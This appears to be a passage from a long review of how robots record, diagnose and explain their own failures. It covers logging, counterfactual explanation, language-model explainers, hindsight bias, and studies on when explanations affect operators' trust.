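A robot that saves all its data soon fills its storage. Han and Norton cite a 2012 study in which a research robot called HERB typically produced 0.1 gigabytes of data a minute and 0.5 at busy times. An eight-hour shift at those rates would produce between 48 and 240 gigabytes. Both Regulation 157 and the ethical black box draft allow new entries to overwrite the oldest ones, so the record of a fault may be gone if nobody notices the fault for weeks.

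Short entries about decisions take far less space than video. A note in Regulation 157 equates 2,500 timestamps with about six months of use, or roughly 14 a day. A robot could keep such entries for months and save detailed sensor data only around important events.

Choosing what counts as an important event is difficult. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from two motor industry associations, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that a lorry must keep for several months. A robot that saves details only when it detects a slip may save too little. If it puts a bracket in the wrong slot without detecting the mistake, it won't save the data that could explain it.

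The sampling rate involves a similar compromise. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group chose ten samples a second over two for vehicles' event data recorders. Industry objected to the burden, but regulators wanted enough detail to reconstruct accidents. Ten samples a second would give about three readings during the bracket's fall, though recording a slip between the fingers could require many more.

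A missing reading can also be ambiguous. If a robot records no force, its fingers may have been empty or its sensor may have failed. UN Regulation 160, in the version on EUR-Lex, requires a vehicle's event data recorder to record when a sensor has failed, and robots need to record this too.

### Clocks that disagree

Small timing errors can make an effect appear to come before its cause. If the force sensor's clock runs 50 milliseconds ahead of the camera's, a bracket may seem to slip before the grip weakens, even though the grip weakened first. If two recorders' clocks are each accurate only to within one second, their timestamps could differ by up to two seconds, which is longer than the emergency in Tempe lasted.

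Winfield and colleagues' format stores both the robot's time and the recorder's time. The example log in their draft unintentionally shows that timestamps alone may not establish the order of events. The commands "Halt" and "Run" have the same timestamp, although seven other records separate them. The record numbers show which command came first, so a robot's log should number its entries as well as timestamp them.

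### Tampering, privacy and access

Winfield and colleagues' draft gives each record a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. If a storage fault changes the record, the code will probably no longer match. But the checksum isn't cryptographic, so someone who deliberately alters a record can calculate a new one. A digital signature would offer better protection, provided nobody who might want to change the log holds the key. Regulation 157 requires "adequate protection against manipulation" without specifying a method.

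A second recorder offers another check on the robot's own record. Uber supplied the data about its own crash, and the NTSB compared the vehicle's movements with separate data from Volvo's control modules, which agreed. But Volvo's modules didn't record how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian, so they couldn't confirm that part of the timeline.

The most useful records are often the most intrusive. Winfield and colleagues' format can store sound and images from people's homes, and the Tempe investigation relied on video of an employee at work. Regulation 157 offers a partial compromise for data that investigators retrieve together with data from an event data recorder. If national law requires it, the former must leave out dates and times and show only how long before the triggering event each entry occurred. This preserves the order of events while making the people involved harder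 to identify. Removing dates and times gives less protection in video, where a face or a room may be recognisable.

Regulation 157 mostly leaves the question of who may read the data to national and regional law. But it requires a standard connection and instructions from the manufacturer, so that investigators don't need the company's own tools. In Tempe, the NTSB relied on Uber to play back the sensor data. An operator who wants to challenge a robot's account of an accident also needs to be able to read the data without the manufacturer's tools, because otherwise the manufacturer controls both the explanation and the evidence for it.

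## Finding the cause of an unexpected outcome

Even with a complete log, software has to turn thousands of readings into an answer such as "the bracket slipped because it was oily". It does this in roughly four steps: detecting that the result differs from the expected one, locating the stage that went wrong, testing possible causes and wording the answer. An error at one step carries over to the next. If the bracket slipped before the robot reached the tray, but the software places the failure at the tray, where the robot opened an empty hand, it will look for the cause in the wrong few seconds of the recording.

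### Noticing the failure and finding where it began

Some failures are easy to detect because an engineer wrote a check for them, such as a minimum weight on the wrist sensor after a grasp. For others, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can compare pictures from before and after each step. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained such a model on about 31,000 examples, many made by altering successful attempts. On three sets of real recordings not used in its training, Guardian correctly judged 77% to 86% of completed steps as successes or failures, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-4o, an older general model.

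False alarms matter too, because the robot may respond by undoing work it did correctly. In one test, a robot arm putting food in a box succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts without a checker and 18 of 20 with Guardian, but only 12 of 20 with Guardian's underlying model before it was trained on failures.

Identifying when a failure happened is harder than detecting that one happened. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both tasks on videos of robots in simulated chemistry laboratories. They compared GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, with a model they had trained on such failures.

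| Task | GPT-5.4 | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Detect whether the attempt failed | 52% | 91% |
| Find the frame where it failed | 16% | 77% |
| Name the type of failure | 39% | 73% |

GPT-5.4's detection score is little better than chance. But the specialised model had an advantage, because these results come from environments it had seen in training.

Software can also mistake a consequence for a cause. After a bracket slips, a camera may record the robot carrying an empty hand across the room and leaving an empty slot in the tray. *F4R* (2026) describes a system that instructs a vision-language model to look for the earliest failure and to treat later drops and empty movements as consequences. For a recording with five events, the system queries the model eight times: once about each event, once about the overall state, once again about the earliest event that looks like a failure,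 and once to combine the answers. Looking for the earliest failure is sensible, but it only works when the cause is visible to the camera. A film of oil present before the slip, for example, may never be visible.

### Testing what would have changed the outcome

Once the software has located the failure, it can test a candidate cause by changing it in a model and working out whether the outcome changes as well. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, developed a way to do this automatically for robots that run on behaviour trees. Consider a small tree of the same shape as their own example:

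1. Deliver the bracket, in this order:
   - check that the bracket is in the gripper;
   - carry it to the tray.
2. If that fails, go back to the bin.

While the robot runs, the software records what each step returned and every change in the robot's situation. It derives part of a causal model from the tree, which shows that the robot carries the bracket only if the check succeeds and goes back to the bin only if the delivery fails. Engineers supply the rest, which here might include the friction rule for a two-fingered grip, with the same coefficients as before (0.4 for dry metal and 0.2 for oily metal).

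Suppose the robot presses with 8 newtons per finger on an oily bracket that weighs 4.9 newtons. The bracket slips out as the arm lifts, so the check fails and the robot returns to the bin. The operator asks, "Why did you go back to the bin instead of going to the tray?" The software changes one thing at a time in the recorded situation.

| Change | Weight the grip can hold | Where the robot goes |
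|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 newtons | The bin |
| The tray is somewhere else | 3.2 newtons | The bin |
| The force is 12 newtons | 4.8 newtons | The bin |
| The force is 16 newtons | 6.4 newtons | The tray |
| The bracket is dry | 6.4 newtons | The tray |
| The check succeeds regardless | 3.2 newtons | The tray, with an empty hand |

Every change that sends the robot to the tray counts as an explanation, so the robot can answer that the bracket was oily or that it pressed with 8 newtons instead of 16. It can also answer that the check failed, which is true but not very helpful. The software considers only a limited set of values for continuous quantities such as force. Pressing with 12 newtons would also have narrowly failed, so if 12 newtons were the highest value on the list, the software would wrongly rule out force as an explanation.

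If no single change produces the outcome in the question, the search tries pairs of changes, then larger combinations. The operator can ask a follow-up question, such as why the bracket was oily. The search can then continue into earlier records if the model includes anything that affects the oil.

To test the search, Love and colleagues ran randomly generated trees twice, changing one starting condition the second time. This altered the robot's behaviour in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and in all 687 the search listed the changed condition among its explanations. It never took more than 0.4 seconds. It also succeeded in all 196 usable cases with a larger tree, which controlled a simulated robot running a memory exercise. Two language models given the same information about the memory exercise named the changed condition in 53% of cases at best. The smaller one, phi4, did so in only 6% of cases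 with the simpler of two prompts, and 188 of its 190 usable answers cited variables that didn't exist. Both models were small even for 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that a better-designed system might get better results from them.

The perfect score partly reflects how the test worked. The causal model for the memory exercise contained the simulation's own rules, so the test shows that the search works when the model is right, but not that engineers can write an accurate model of a real workplace. The search also got full credit if the right explanation was anywhere on its list. In the memory exercise, it returned almost ten explanations per question on average and as many as 37, and an operator would need a much shorter list.

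The method also assumes that the same conditions always produce the same result, whereas a real gripper may hold a bracket on one lift and drop it on the next. Love and colleagues suggest replacing fixed outcomes with probabilities. The answer would then be that drying the bracket would have reduced the chance of a slip from, say, 90% to 5%. Marfil and colleagues cite earlier work on robot failures by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, which used Bayesian networks to represent causes with probabilities.

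### From recordings to a written account

A language model can suggest causes without a hand-written causal model because it can draw on general knowledge of how things go wrong. But it needs the robot's recordings in a form it can process. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), an influential early system, summarises a robot's experience at three levels of detail. The most detailed summary lists the objects in view, their positions and states, and any sounds. The next describes key moments, and the shortest describes the scene at the end of each subgoal, such as "put the pot on the burner".

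The software starts with the shortest summary and asks GPT-4 whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If the robot missed one, the software gives GPT-4 the key moments up to that point and asks what caused the failure. If the robot achieved every subgoal but the task failed, it asks what was wrong with the plan. In one example, a robot meant to boil water tried to put a pot on the burner at 44 seconds, but its gripper was empty. The summary included the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, so GPT-4 could explain that the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

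In simulation, human evaluators judged REFLECT's explanations correct and informative for 88% of execution failures (failures in carrying out a plan) and 84% of planning failures (failures in the plan itself). The system got exact data from the simulator on which objects were present and what state they were in. With recordings from a real robot arm, it correctly explained 11 of 16 execution failures and 11 of 14 planning failures. It explained only 8 of the 16 execution failures without sound, and 7 when GPT-4 received the summary all at once instead of in stages.

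REFLECT is less effective for faults in low-level control, such as a badly judged force, because its summaries mostly describe objects. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RONAR, which adds the robot's joint positions and a history of its plan. On 70 recordings of a home robot, RONAR improved on REFLECT's explanations by about 11% and on those of an image-only version by 19%. The researchers tested it on one robot in one home and found it slow because it calls a language model twice for each passage.

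Summaries also leave things out. RONAR's recordings averaged 1,018 frames. When the software used all its types of data to select about 87 frames from each, those frames captured only 66% of the failures, so any account the language model gave of the rest was a guess.

Data from inside the robot also helped in a more recent system. In tests of the assistive robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, a language model given information from the robot's software modules correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of errors in the robot's record of the state of things, such as whether a door was open. A model given only images was considerably less accurate.

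### A separate explainer for each part of the robot

Adding internal data helps only if the software can pick out the relevant part. HEXAR, the home-robot system from Love and colleagues, gives each part of the robot its own explainer and uses a selector to choose between them. The robot could plan tasks, move between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend pizzas, and the five explainers work in different ways:

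- For planning, a language model reads the instruction, the plan and the status of each step.
- For navigation, a language model reads the navigation logs after software has removed repetitive entries.
- For requests for help, the counterfactual search for behaviour trees, in an adapted form, tests possible causes.
- For speech, a template reports when the robot ran out of time to finish a sentence.
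- For pizza recommendations, a statistical method called LIME finds the ingredient that most influenced the choice.

The selector first checks the latest plan. If the plan was invalid or one of its steps failed, the selector chooses the explainer for that part of the robot. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the person's question.

The researchers created 20 situations for a real robot in a studio apartment, such as obstacles blocking its route or a person refusing to help. They recorded each situation with three versions of the task and asked three questions about each recording, ranging from "What happened?" to "Why did it take you so long?" This produced 180 explanations per method. They compared HEXAR with a single language model given all the logs, and with a system that ran all five explainers and used a language model to combine their answers.

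| Result | HEXAR | Single language model | All five explainers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false fact | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Found the root cause with no false facts | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 seconds | 7.9 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

The last column suggests that much of HEXAR's advantage comes from leaving out irrelevant explainers. In one situation, the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only this reason. The combined system gave it too, but falsely added that the plan had been wrong. An operator who believed both statements would unplug the robot and then waste time looking for a mistake in the plan.

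HEXAR chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180. In the one exception, the robot's plan for delivering a book left out the trip to the living room. When asked why it hadn't gone there, the robot replied that it didn't have enough information. The selector had chosen the navigation explainer instead of the planning one. The failure was at least harmless, since the robot didn't invent a reason.

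These results are strong, but they come from a narrow test of one robot in one home, and none of the 20 situations required the robot to grip anything or apply force. The researchers created the situations themselves, so they knew every cause in advance, and they gave the navigation explainer examples of possible faults. The study therefore can't show how HEXAR would handle a fault that nobody had anticipated. Three of the authors also judged the explanations, although they didn't know which method had produced each one and disagreed on only about 1% of their judgements.

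The 180 explanations come from only 20 situations, so they are not fully independent. The single language model had the most trouble with requests for help, which made up eight of the 20 situations, but it was competitive on navigation, planning and the simpler skills. Every method used phi4, a model small enough to run on a home computer, so a stronger model might narrow the gap.

### When two causes act together

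Each situation in HEXAR's test had one correct root cause, but removing a single fault doesn't always prevent a failure. *Which Hand Was Late?* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) simulated a robot that opens locked doors with two arms. One arm holds a key turned against a spring while the other pushes the door. The door opens only if the arms act at the same time and the push is strong enough, and the robot can't sense how strong that is.

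In 119 of the 758 attempts, the arms acted at different times and the push was also too weak. When the researchers replayed these attempts with only the timing corrected, the door opened in three. It opened in none when they only reduced the force needed, and in all 119 when they made both changes. An accurate explanation of nearly all these failures therefore has to include both causes, which the counterfactual search can find when it tests causes in pairs.

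The location of the sensors also affects which cause the software finds. If the arm with the key is late, the other arm still pushes as planned. A force sensor on the pushing arm registers a normal push, but the door doesn't open, so software that relies on this sensor is likely to misdiagnose the push as too weak. A robot that acted on this diagnosis would push harder, which wouldn't help and could damage the door. The positions of both arms together showed almost perfectly which one had been late. This result may not carry over to other robots, because it disappeared when the arms started at random times.

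Some causes cannot be identified from the recording. When the key arm was late, no sensor could show whether the push would have been strong enough, because the robot never pushed while the key was turned. Bonin and colleagues calculated that even the best possible method would do no better than guessing. An honest explanation from the robot would be "My arms were out of time, and I can't tell whether I also pushed too weakly."

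That account also led to better repairs than a single confident diagnosis. In 386 attempts, both arms did their jobs but the timing, the force or both were wrong. Each version of the software had two tries at repairing each attempt. Software that always named one cause repaired 211. Software that corrected the more likely problem first, and then both if that failed, repaired 297. Software that was given the true cause also repaired 297, but needed fewer second tries. A second try carries little risk in simulation, but a real robot pushing harder on a jammed door may break something, so the operator should decide whether to allow it.

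### Causes the software has no name for

Many systems choose a cause from a fixed list. *LabRobFail* has 11 types of failure, and *F4R* has eight labels for one of its tasks, including "object slipped", "collision" and "uncertain". A label like "object slipped" describes what happened without explaining it, and an operator wouldn't know from any of the eight to wipe oil off a bracket. "Uncertain" is arguably the most important label, because without it the model would have to choose a wrong cause whenever the right one was missing.

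The counterfactual search has a similar weakness. Suppose the engineers' model includes friction but not oil. The search can still find, correctly, that a force of 16 newtons would have held the bracket. But an operator who acts on this finding may raise the force for every bracket and crush a fragile one, instead of cleaning the one that slipped. The operator could not tell from the answer that the model was missing a cause.

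Language models can suggest causes that nobody listed in advance. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, trained a model to write its own explanation and revise its answer over several rounds. They report improvements of up to 100% over earlier methods in the quality of its reasoning. But such a model can also suggest a cause that the recording doesn't support. A safer answer would separate the evidence from the guess, for example: "The bracket slipped at a measured 8 newtons, so friction was lower than I estimated. Oil is one possible reason, but I have no sensor that detects it."

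### Fluent accounts that are false

Bonin and colleagues showed a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, two images of each failed attempt and asked in three wordings whether the arm with the key had been late. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its answers scored 0.98 with one wording and 0.47 with another. Yet a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to identify the late arm almost perfectly, whichever arm it was. The model contained the right information, but whether that information reached the answer depended on the wording. An operator who asks only once cannot know whether they chose a good wording.

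The usual ways of scoring explanations can miss such errors. One method counts the words an explanation shares with a correct one. "The push hand was late" and "The tool hand was late" share four of their five words but name different hands. Qi and colleagues had a language model judge whether each explanation matched the correct one. This handles differences in wording better, but the judge can also be wrong. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) found that existing scores for explanations were a poor guide to whether a vision-language model's answer was correct. It proposes checking, among other things, whether the details in the explanation appear in the image.

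Another test is to change the evidence behind the model's stated reason. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, edited images to alter whatever a model had given as its reason, then repeated the question. For example, if a model's stated reason for a slip is a shiny patch of oil, its diagnosis should change when the patch is gone. In their tests of several models on 120 images of everyday scenes, the stated reasons often failed. Passing would show only that the patch influenced the model's diagnosis. Someone would have to wipe the bracket and try the lift again to learn whether oil made it slip.

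HEXAR's results show why a single measure isn't enough to evaluate explanations. The combined system was nearly as good as HEXAR at finding the root cause (92% against 97%). But almost a third of the combined system's explanations included something false, and an operator couldn't have told which part to believe.

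## How an account after the event differs from a justification before it

An operator can learn from a diagnosis why a part fell and still not know whether the robot was wrong to lift it that way. The answer depends on what information the robot could have had before the lift, which people judge poorly when they have just watched the part fall.

### A lid that slips

Suppose a two-fingered gripper has to lift a 12-kilogram lid, which weighs about 118 newtons. If we ignore acceleration, the friction rule from the bracket example means that the grip holds while 2μN ≥ 118. The robot estimates the friction coefficient at 0.5, so each finger must press with at least 118 newtons. The robot rejects 200 newtons because that much force may dent the lid, and uses 150 to leave a margin, but the lid slips.

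If the sensors measured 150 newtons and the weight was right, the coefficient must have been below 118 / (2 × 150), or about 0.39, but the slip doesn't show how far below. The table gives the weight each grip can support at three possible values of the coefficient.

| Force per finger | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.35 | Friction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 newtons | 150 newtons | 105 newtons | 75 newtons |
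| 170 newtons | 170 newtons | 119 newtons | 85 newtons |
| 200 newtons | 200 newtons | 140 newtons | 100 newtons |

Suppose an engineer tests the lid and measures a friction coefficient of 0.35. The low friction then explains the slip, and 200 newtons would have held the lid. Even 170 would have held it, though only just. If the coefficient had been 0.25, the lid would have slipped at 200 newtons as well. The robot therefore can't conclude from the slip alone that 200 newtons would have held the lid.

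Even with the measurement, the slip doesn't prove that 150 newtons was a bad choice. The stronger grip helps only if the coefficient lies between about 0.30 and 0.39, where 200 newtons holds the lid and 150 doesn't. Let p be the probability of this, judged on the information available before the lift. Suppose that 200 newtons dents one lid in ten, that 150 newtons never does, and that dropping a lid costs as much as 20 dents. Of the two forces, 200 newtons is the better choice only if

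p × 20 > 0.1 × 1,

which means that p must be above 0.5%. If one in every 1,000 similar lids had been that slippery, p was about 0.1% and the robot chose well. If 20 in every 1,000 had been, p was about 2% and it chose badly, although 98% of such lids would have given it no trouble.

An investigator judging the choice therefore needs to know how much friction had varied on similar lids and whether any sensor had detected something unusual about this one. The severity of each outcome matters just as much. If a falling lid could injure someone, and the operator's company treats that as 2,000 times worse than a dent, the limit for p drops to 0.005%, or one lid in 20,000. The investigator should also ask whether the robot had better options than these two, such as pressing with 170 newtons or raising the lid by a centimetre to test the grip. A robot that used 0.5 without estimating how wrong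 it might be had only a weak justification, whether or not the lid fell.

### The same grip, explained twice

| | Justification before the lift | Post-hoc account |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot knows | An estimate of friction and its likely error | The estimate, the measured force and the slip |
| What it compares | 150 newtons with other forces it could use | The slip with the lift it expected |
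| What it claims | 150 newtons is the best choice given the risks | Low friction caused the slip |
| How to check it | Examine the estimates, costs and options available at the time | Measure the friction and repeat the lift |

A robot's justification before acting and its account afterwards can be right or wrong independently. The robot might have a sound reason for using 150 newtons and then wrongly blame the slip on a motor fault. It might also choose the force recklessly and then explain the friction accurately.

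The timing of an explanation doesn't always show which kind it is. After the slip, an operator can still ask "Why did you use 150 newtons?", and the right answer is the original justification, without anything the robot has learned since. Usage of the terms varies in the field. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, write of explanations that "justify" past actions. In their example, a rover inspecting a nuclear waste store goes to waypoint C instead of B. When its operator asks why, the software looks up the stored belief that an obstacle blocked the way to B.

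Their design answers questions about the future with a different mechanism, a dry run. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint, the software tests the instruction on the rover's decision-making software without moving the rover, and reports which rule blocks it. This is a good way to test whether a robot will obey a safety rule. It would not have revealed the problem with the lid, because a dry run would have used the same friction estimate of 0.5 and approved the grip.

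The listener's situation may also have changed by the time an account arrives. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) separates the context of an explanation from the context of the event it explains. Its example is a person who gives up on a smart coffee machine and gets a notification about it later. With a robot, the operator who reads the account of a lift may work a different shift from the operator who approved the lift, and may never have seen the justification.

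### What a witness can work out

Someone who watched the action can need less explanation than someone deciding whether to allow it. Chakraborti and colleagues raise this in the discussion of their 2018 study. If a robot passes through a corridor that the operator thought was full of rubble, the operator can infer that the rubble wasn't there, so the robot no longer has to explain why its plan could work. In the three-route example, an operator who sees the robot go through the door on B doesn't need to hear that the door was open, but still needs to hear that corridor A was blocked.

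Chakraborti and colleagues propose this as a way to shorten explanations but didn't test it. It probably works best for facts that a success makes obvious. An operator who sees the lid rise knows that the grip held, but not by how much. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, two fingers pressing with 150 newtons each can support 120 newtons, only 2 more than the lid weighs, and the lift looks the same as one with a much larger margin.

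Operators are also unlikely to ask about a lift that succeeds by a narrow margin. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports that the more a kitchen robot's action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. An operator who asks only about surprises will hear about dropped lids but not near misses. The robot should therefore report a narrow margin without being asked.

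If the operator saw a lid slip during a failed lift, the robot's account afterward can skip the visible events and give the measurements.

### Judging a choice after seeing the result

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that made the bias well known. Students read about an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some first read that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for most of them.

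In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had happened rated it likelier than students who didn't know the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Asking students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome only reduced the difference to 9.2 points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students told of a British victory gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution. Similarly, an engineer who knows that the lid slipped may give great weight to a faint shine in a camera image that nobody would have noticed otherwise.

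On average, being told of an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. If it doubled the odds for the lid, an engineer would remember a risk of 0.3% as about 0.6%, which is above the 0.5% limit and would make a sound choice look like a mistake. This is only an illustration, because the outcomes in the experiments had initial probabilities of 6% to 44%.

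FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work, with 890 people, and two failed ones. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies found hindsight bias in many experimental and real settings, including safety engineering. It seems reasonable to expect the bias among people investigating robots, but not to rely on any particular figure for its size.

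Outcome bias is the separate error of judging a decision by its result even when the risks are known. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the students had the same information about the risk both times.

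The students saw both versions, and many repeated their earlier answers from memory, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version. The effect was large and appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

Outcomes also affect how people judge machines. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid. Wrong advice reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong than when the person ignored the advice and answered correctly, although the advice was equally bad in both cases. An operator might similarly forgive a robot's bad friction estimate if the lid happens to hold.

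A bad outcome can still be fair evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey explain that this depends on whether the person judging has all the information the decision-maker had. If the robot kept no record of its estimates, a slip is some reason to suspect that it ignored a high risk. If the investigator has the robot's estimates, costs and options, the slip is no further evidence about the quality of the choice.

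The slip also affects the choice of grip for the next lift. If one of the previous 1,000 lids was too slippery, the count is now two in 1,001, or about 0.2%, and 150 newtons is still the better choice. But if the oil came from a machine that is still leaking onto the lids, the old count no longer applies, and using 150 newtons again would be hard to justify.

### Storing the justification as a prediction

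A robot can keep hindsight from changing its justification by saving it before acting, in a form that can be checked against later events. For the lid, it might save this: "Expected friction 0.5. Chance of a slip at 150 newtons, 0.1%. Chance of a dent at 200 newtons, 10%." The record should also include the other options and the evidence for each number.

People's memories can't replace a justification stored before the event. Fischhoff describes a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, in which people estimated beforehand how likely various events were. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An operator who approved the lift may likewise wrongly remember having had doubts. A language model that writes the justification after the slip, with the slip in its input, could also make the danger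 look more obvious than it was. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might, and a stored justification would give them something to reconstruct it from.

It would also let engineers test the robot's estimates over many lifts. If the robot predicts a 0.1% chance of a slip, one slip is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong, but five in 1,000 lifts are much stronger evidence. If the prediction were right and the slips were independent, five or more would occur in only about one in 270 such runs. Fischhoff argues that people who underestimate how surprising the past was have little reason to revise their ideas about how the world works. Without such a test, an engineer who thinks the slip was obvious may blame the choice of force and leave a faulty friction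 model in place.

A prediction can be too vague to be wrong. For example, "friction between 0.2 and 0.8" fits nearly any lid, and developers who expect blame for wrong predictions have a motive to make them vague. Scoring the robot on precision as well as accuracy would reduce this problem. Accurate predictions also wouldn't show that a learned policy acts on them, since the robot's stated reasons may have no influence on its grip.

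Operators' decisions can distort the test too. If they refuse every lift that looks risky, the robot's predictions about those lifts can't be checked against outcomes, and the remaining predictions don't show how it handles the hardest cases. A written justification may also lead investigators to examine only the options it lists, when the real mistake was failing to consider a test lift.

These are good reasons to treat the record as one piece of evidence among several, but it is still worth keeping because nobody can reliably recover the numbers once the outcome is known. The record won't prevent outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's study knew the exact risk and still rated the physician lower when the patient died. An investigator could avoid this by having someone who doesn't know the result judge the stored justification.

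### Experiments on when to explain

Most experiments on timing give people similar reasons at different moments, so they don't compare a justification with an account of something going wrong. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested 32 people in a simulated self-driving car. Each person took four drives, each with three unexpected events. In one drive, the car explained its actions seven seconds beforehand ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."), and in another, within a second afterwards. In a third, it gave a reason and then asked for permission, and in the fourth, it explained nothing.

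| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust ratings | Higher for explanations beforehand than for each alternative |
| Trust rankings | Explaining beforehand and asking permission both ranked above explaining afterwards |
| Preference | Explaining beforehand beat no explanation and asking permission |
| Anxiety and mental workload | No significant differences |

When Du and colleagues averaged the trust ratings for drives with explanations before and after, they found no significant difference from drives with no explanation. Asking for permission gave people the most control, but it made the car seem less intelligent than explaining beforehand did. Du and colleagues also conclude that people preferred explanations beforehand to explanations afterwards, but the comparisons they report don't show a significant difference between the two.

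The study provides only moderate support for explaining early. Each drive had different events, which may themselves have affected trust. For example, a truck stopped abruptly in the drive with explanations afterwards. An early explanation also warned people that the car was about to slow down or stop, and the study didn't test whether a warning without a reason would have worked as well. Most importantly for operators, the car always acted reasonably and nobody could take over, so the results can't show whether an early explanation helps people stop a bad action.

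Earlier driving studies fit the same pattern. Du and colleagues summarise three in which explanations came beforehand, and all three found some benefit. They also describe one in which a car explained afterwards why it had asked the driver to take over. Trust didn't rise significantly, but people felt they understood the system better. A late explanation may still be worth giving if the aim is to learn from an event rather than to feel comfortable during it.

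Results with robots are less consistent. *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (2021) describes a preregistered study in which a social robot explained an undesirable behaviour either before or after carrying it out. Explaining beforehand did not have the effect that the researchers expected. An early explanation may do little to improve people's opinion of a robot if they dislike the action itself.

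LeMasurier (2024) comes closer to comparing the two kinds of explanation. One system predicted problems and explained them in advance, while another detected failures and explained them afterward. People rated the predictive system as more intelligent and trustworthy, and its explanations as more understandable and timely. However, a robot that predicts a problem is more capable than one that detects it too late, so the ratings may partly reflect this ability rather than the timing of the explanations.

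Research from 2025 and 2026 has looked more at how people regain confidence in a robot after it disappoints them. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Their confidence in the robot fell after a failure and recovered when they saw it succeed, without any explanation or apology. A study of post-hoc accounts therefore needs a comparison group that gets no account. Otherwise, researchers may credit the explanation with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

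*When Robots Say No* (2025) studied a robot teammate that declined to help immediately in a firefighting game with 38 players. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time with an explanation. The study did not vary the timing of the explanation.

The best moment to explain may also depend on what the person is doing. Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues write in *Timing Matters* that the ideal timing is still unclear, especially when people's mental workload varies. In *When2Talk* (2026), an in-car agent decides for each event whether to speak at once, wait or stay silent. For a robot about to lift a heavy lid, waiting to explain until the operator is free makes sense only if the robot also delays the lift.

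Researchers would have to vary the choice and the result separately to test whether operators can tell a sound choice from a lucky one. Some operators would see a lid fall after the robot had made a well-supported estimate of a 0.1% risk, and others would see a lid hold after the robot had accepted a 2% risk. If operators rated the second robot higher even when they could read the stored estimates, access to the record alone would not be enough to prevent outcome bias.

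## What explanations do to operators' understanding, trust and decisions

Most people want a robot to explain itself when something goes wrong, but that doesn't show that explanations help them supervise it. An operator may like an explanation, trust the robot more after hearing it and still approve the wrong action. Few experiments with robots have tested whether explanations improve operators' decisions.

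### When people want a reason

In the preregistered study *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors or being unable to do a task, and said whether and how the robot should respond. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot succeeded. Apologising or asking for help suited far fewer situations. The researchers found no link between participants' preferences and personal factors such as their general attitude to robots.

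People seem to want a reason even when the robot's movements provide clues. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. The researchers varied how much the robot's movements revealed about the problem and whether it shook its head. People wanted an explanation in all six versions, but they asked what the robot was trying to do if it kept moving its arm, and why it had disobeyed if it shook its head without moving its arm.

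*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* measured the effect of surprise. Thirty-three people from academic institutions read about a robot doing kitchen chores. In one example, a person asks the robot to load cups from the table into the dishwasher, and the robot goes to the dishwasher first. Each extra point of surprise, on a scale from 1 to 5, multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. The fitted formula is

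odds = 0.22 × 3.3^s,

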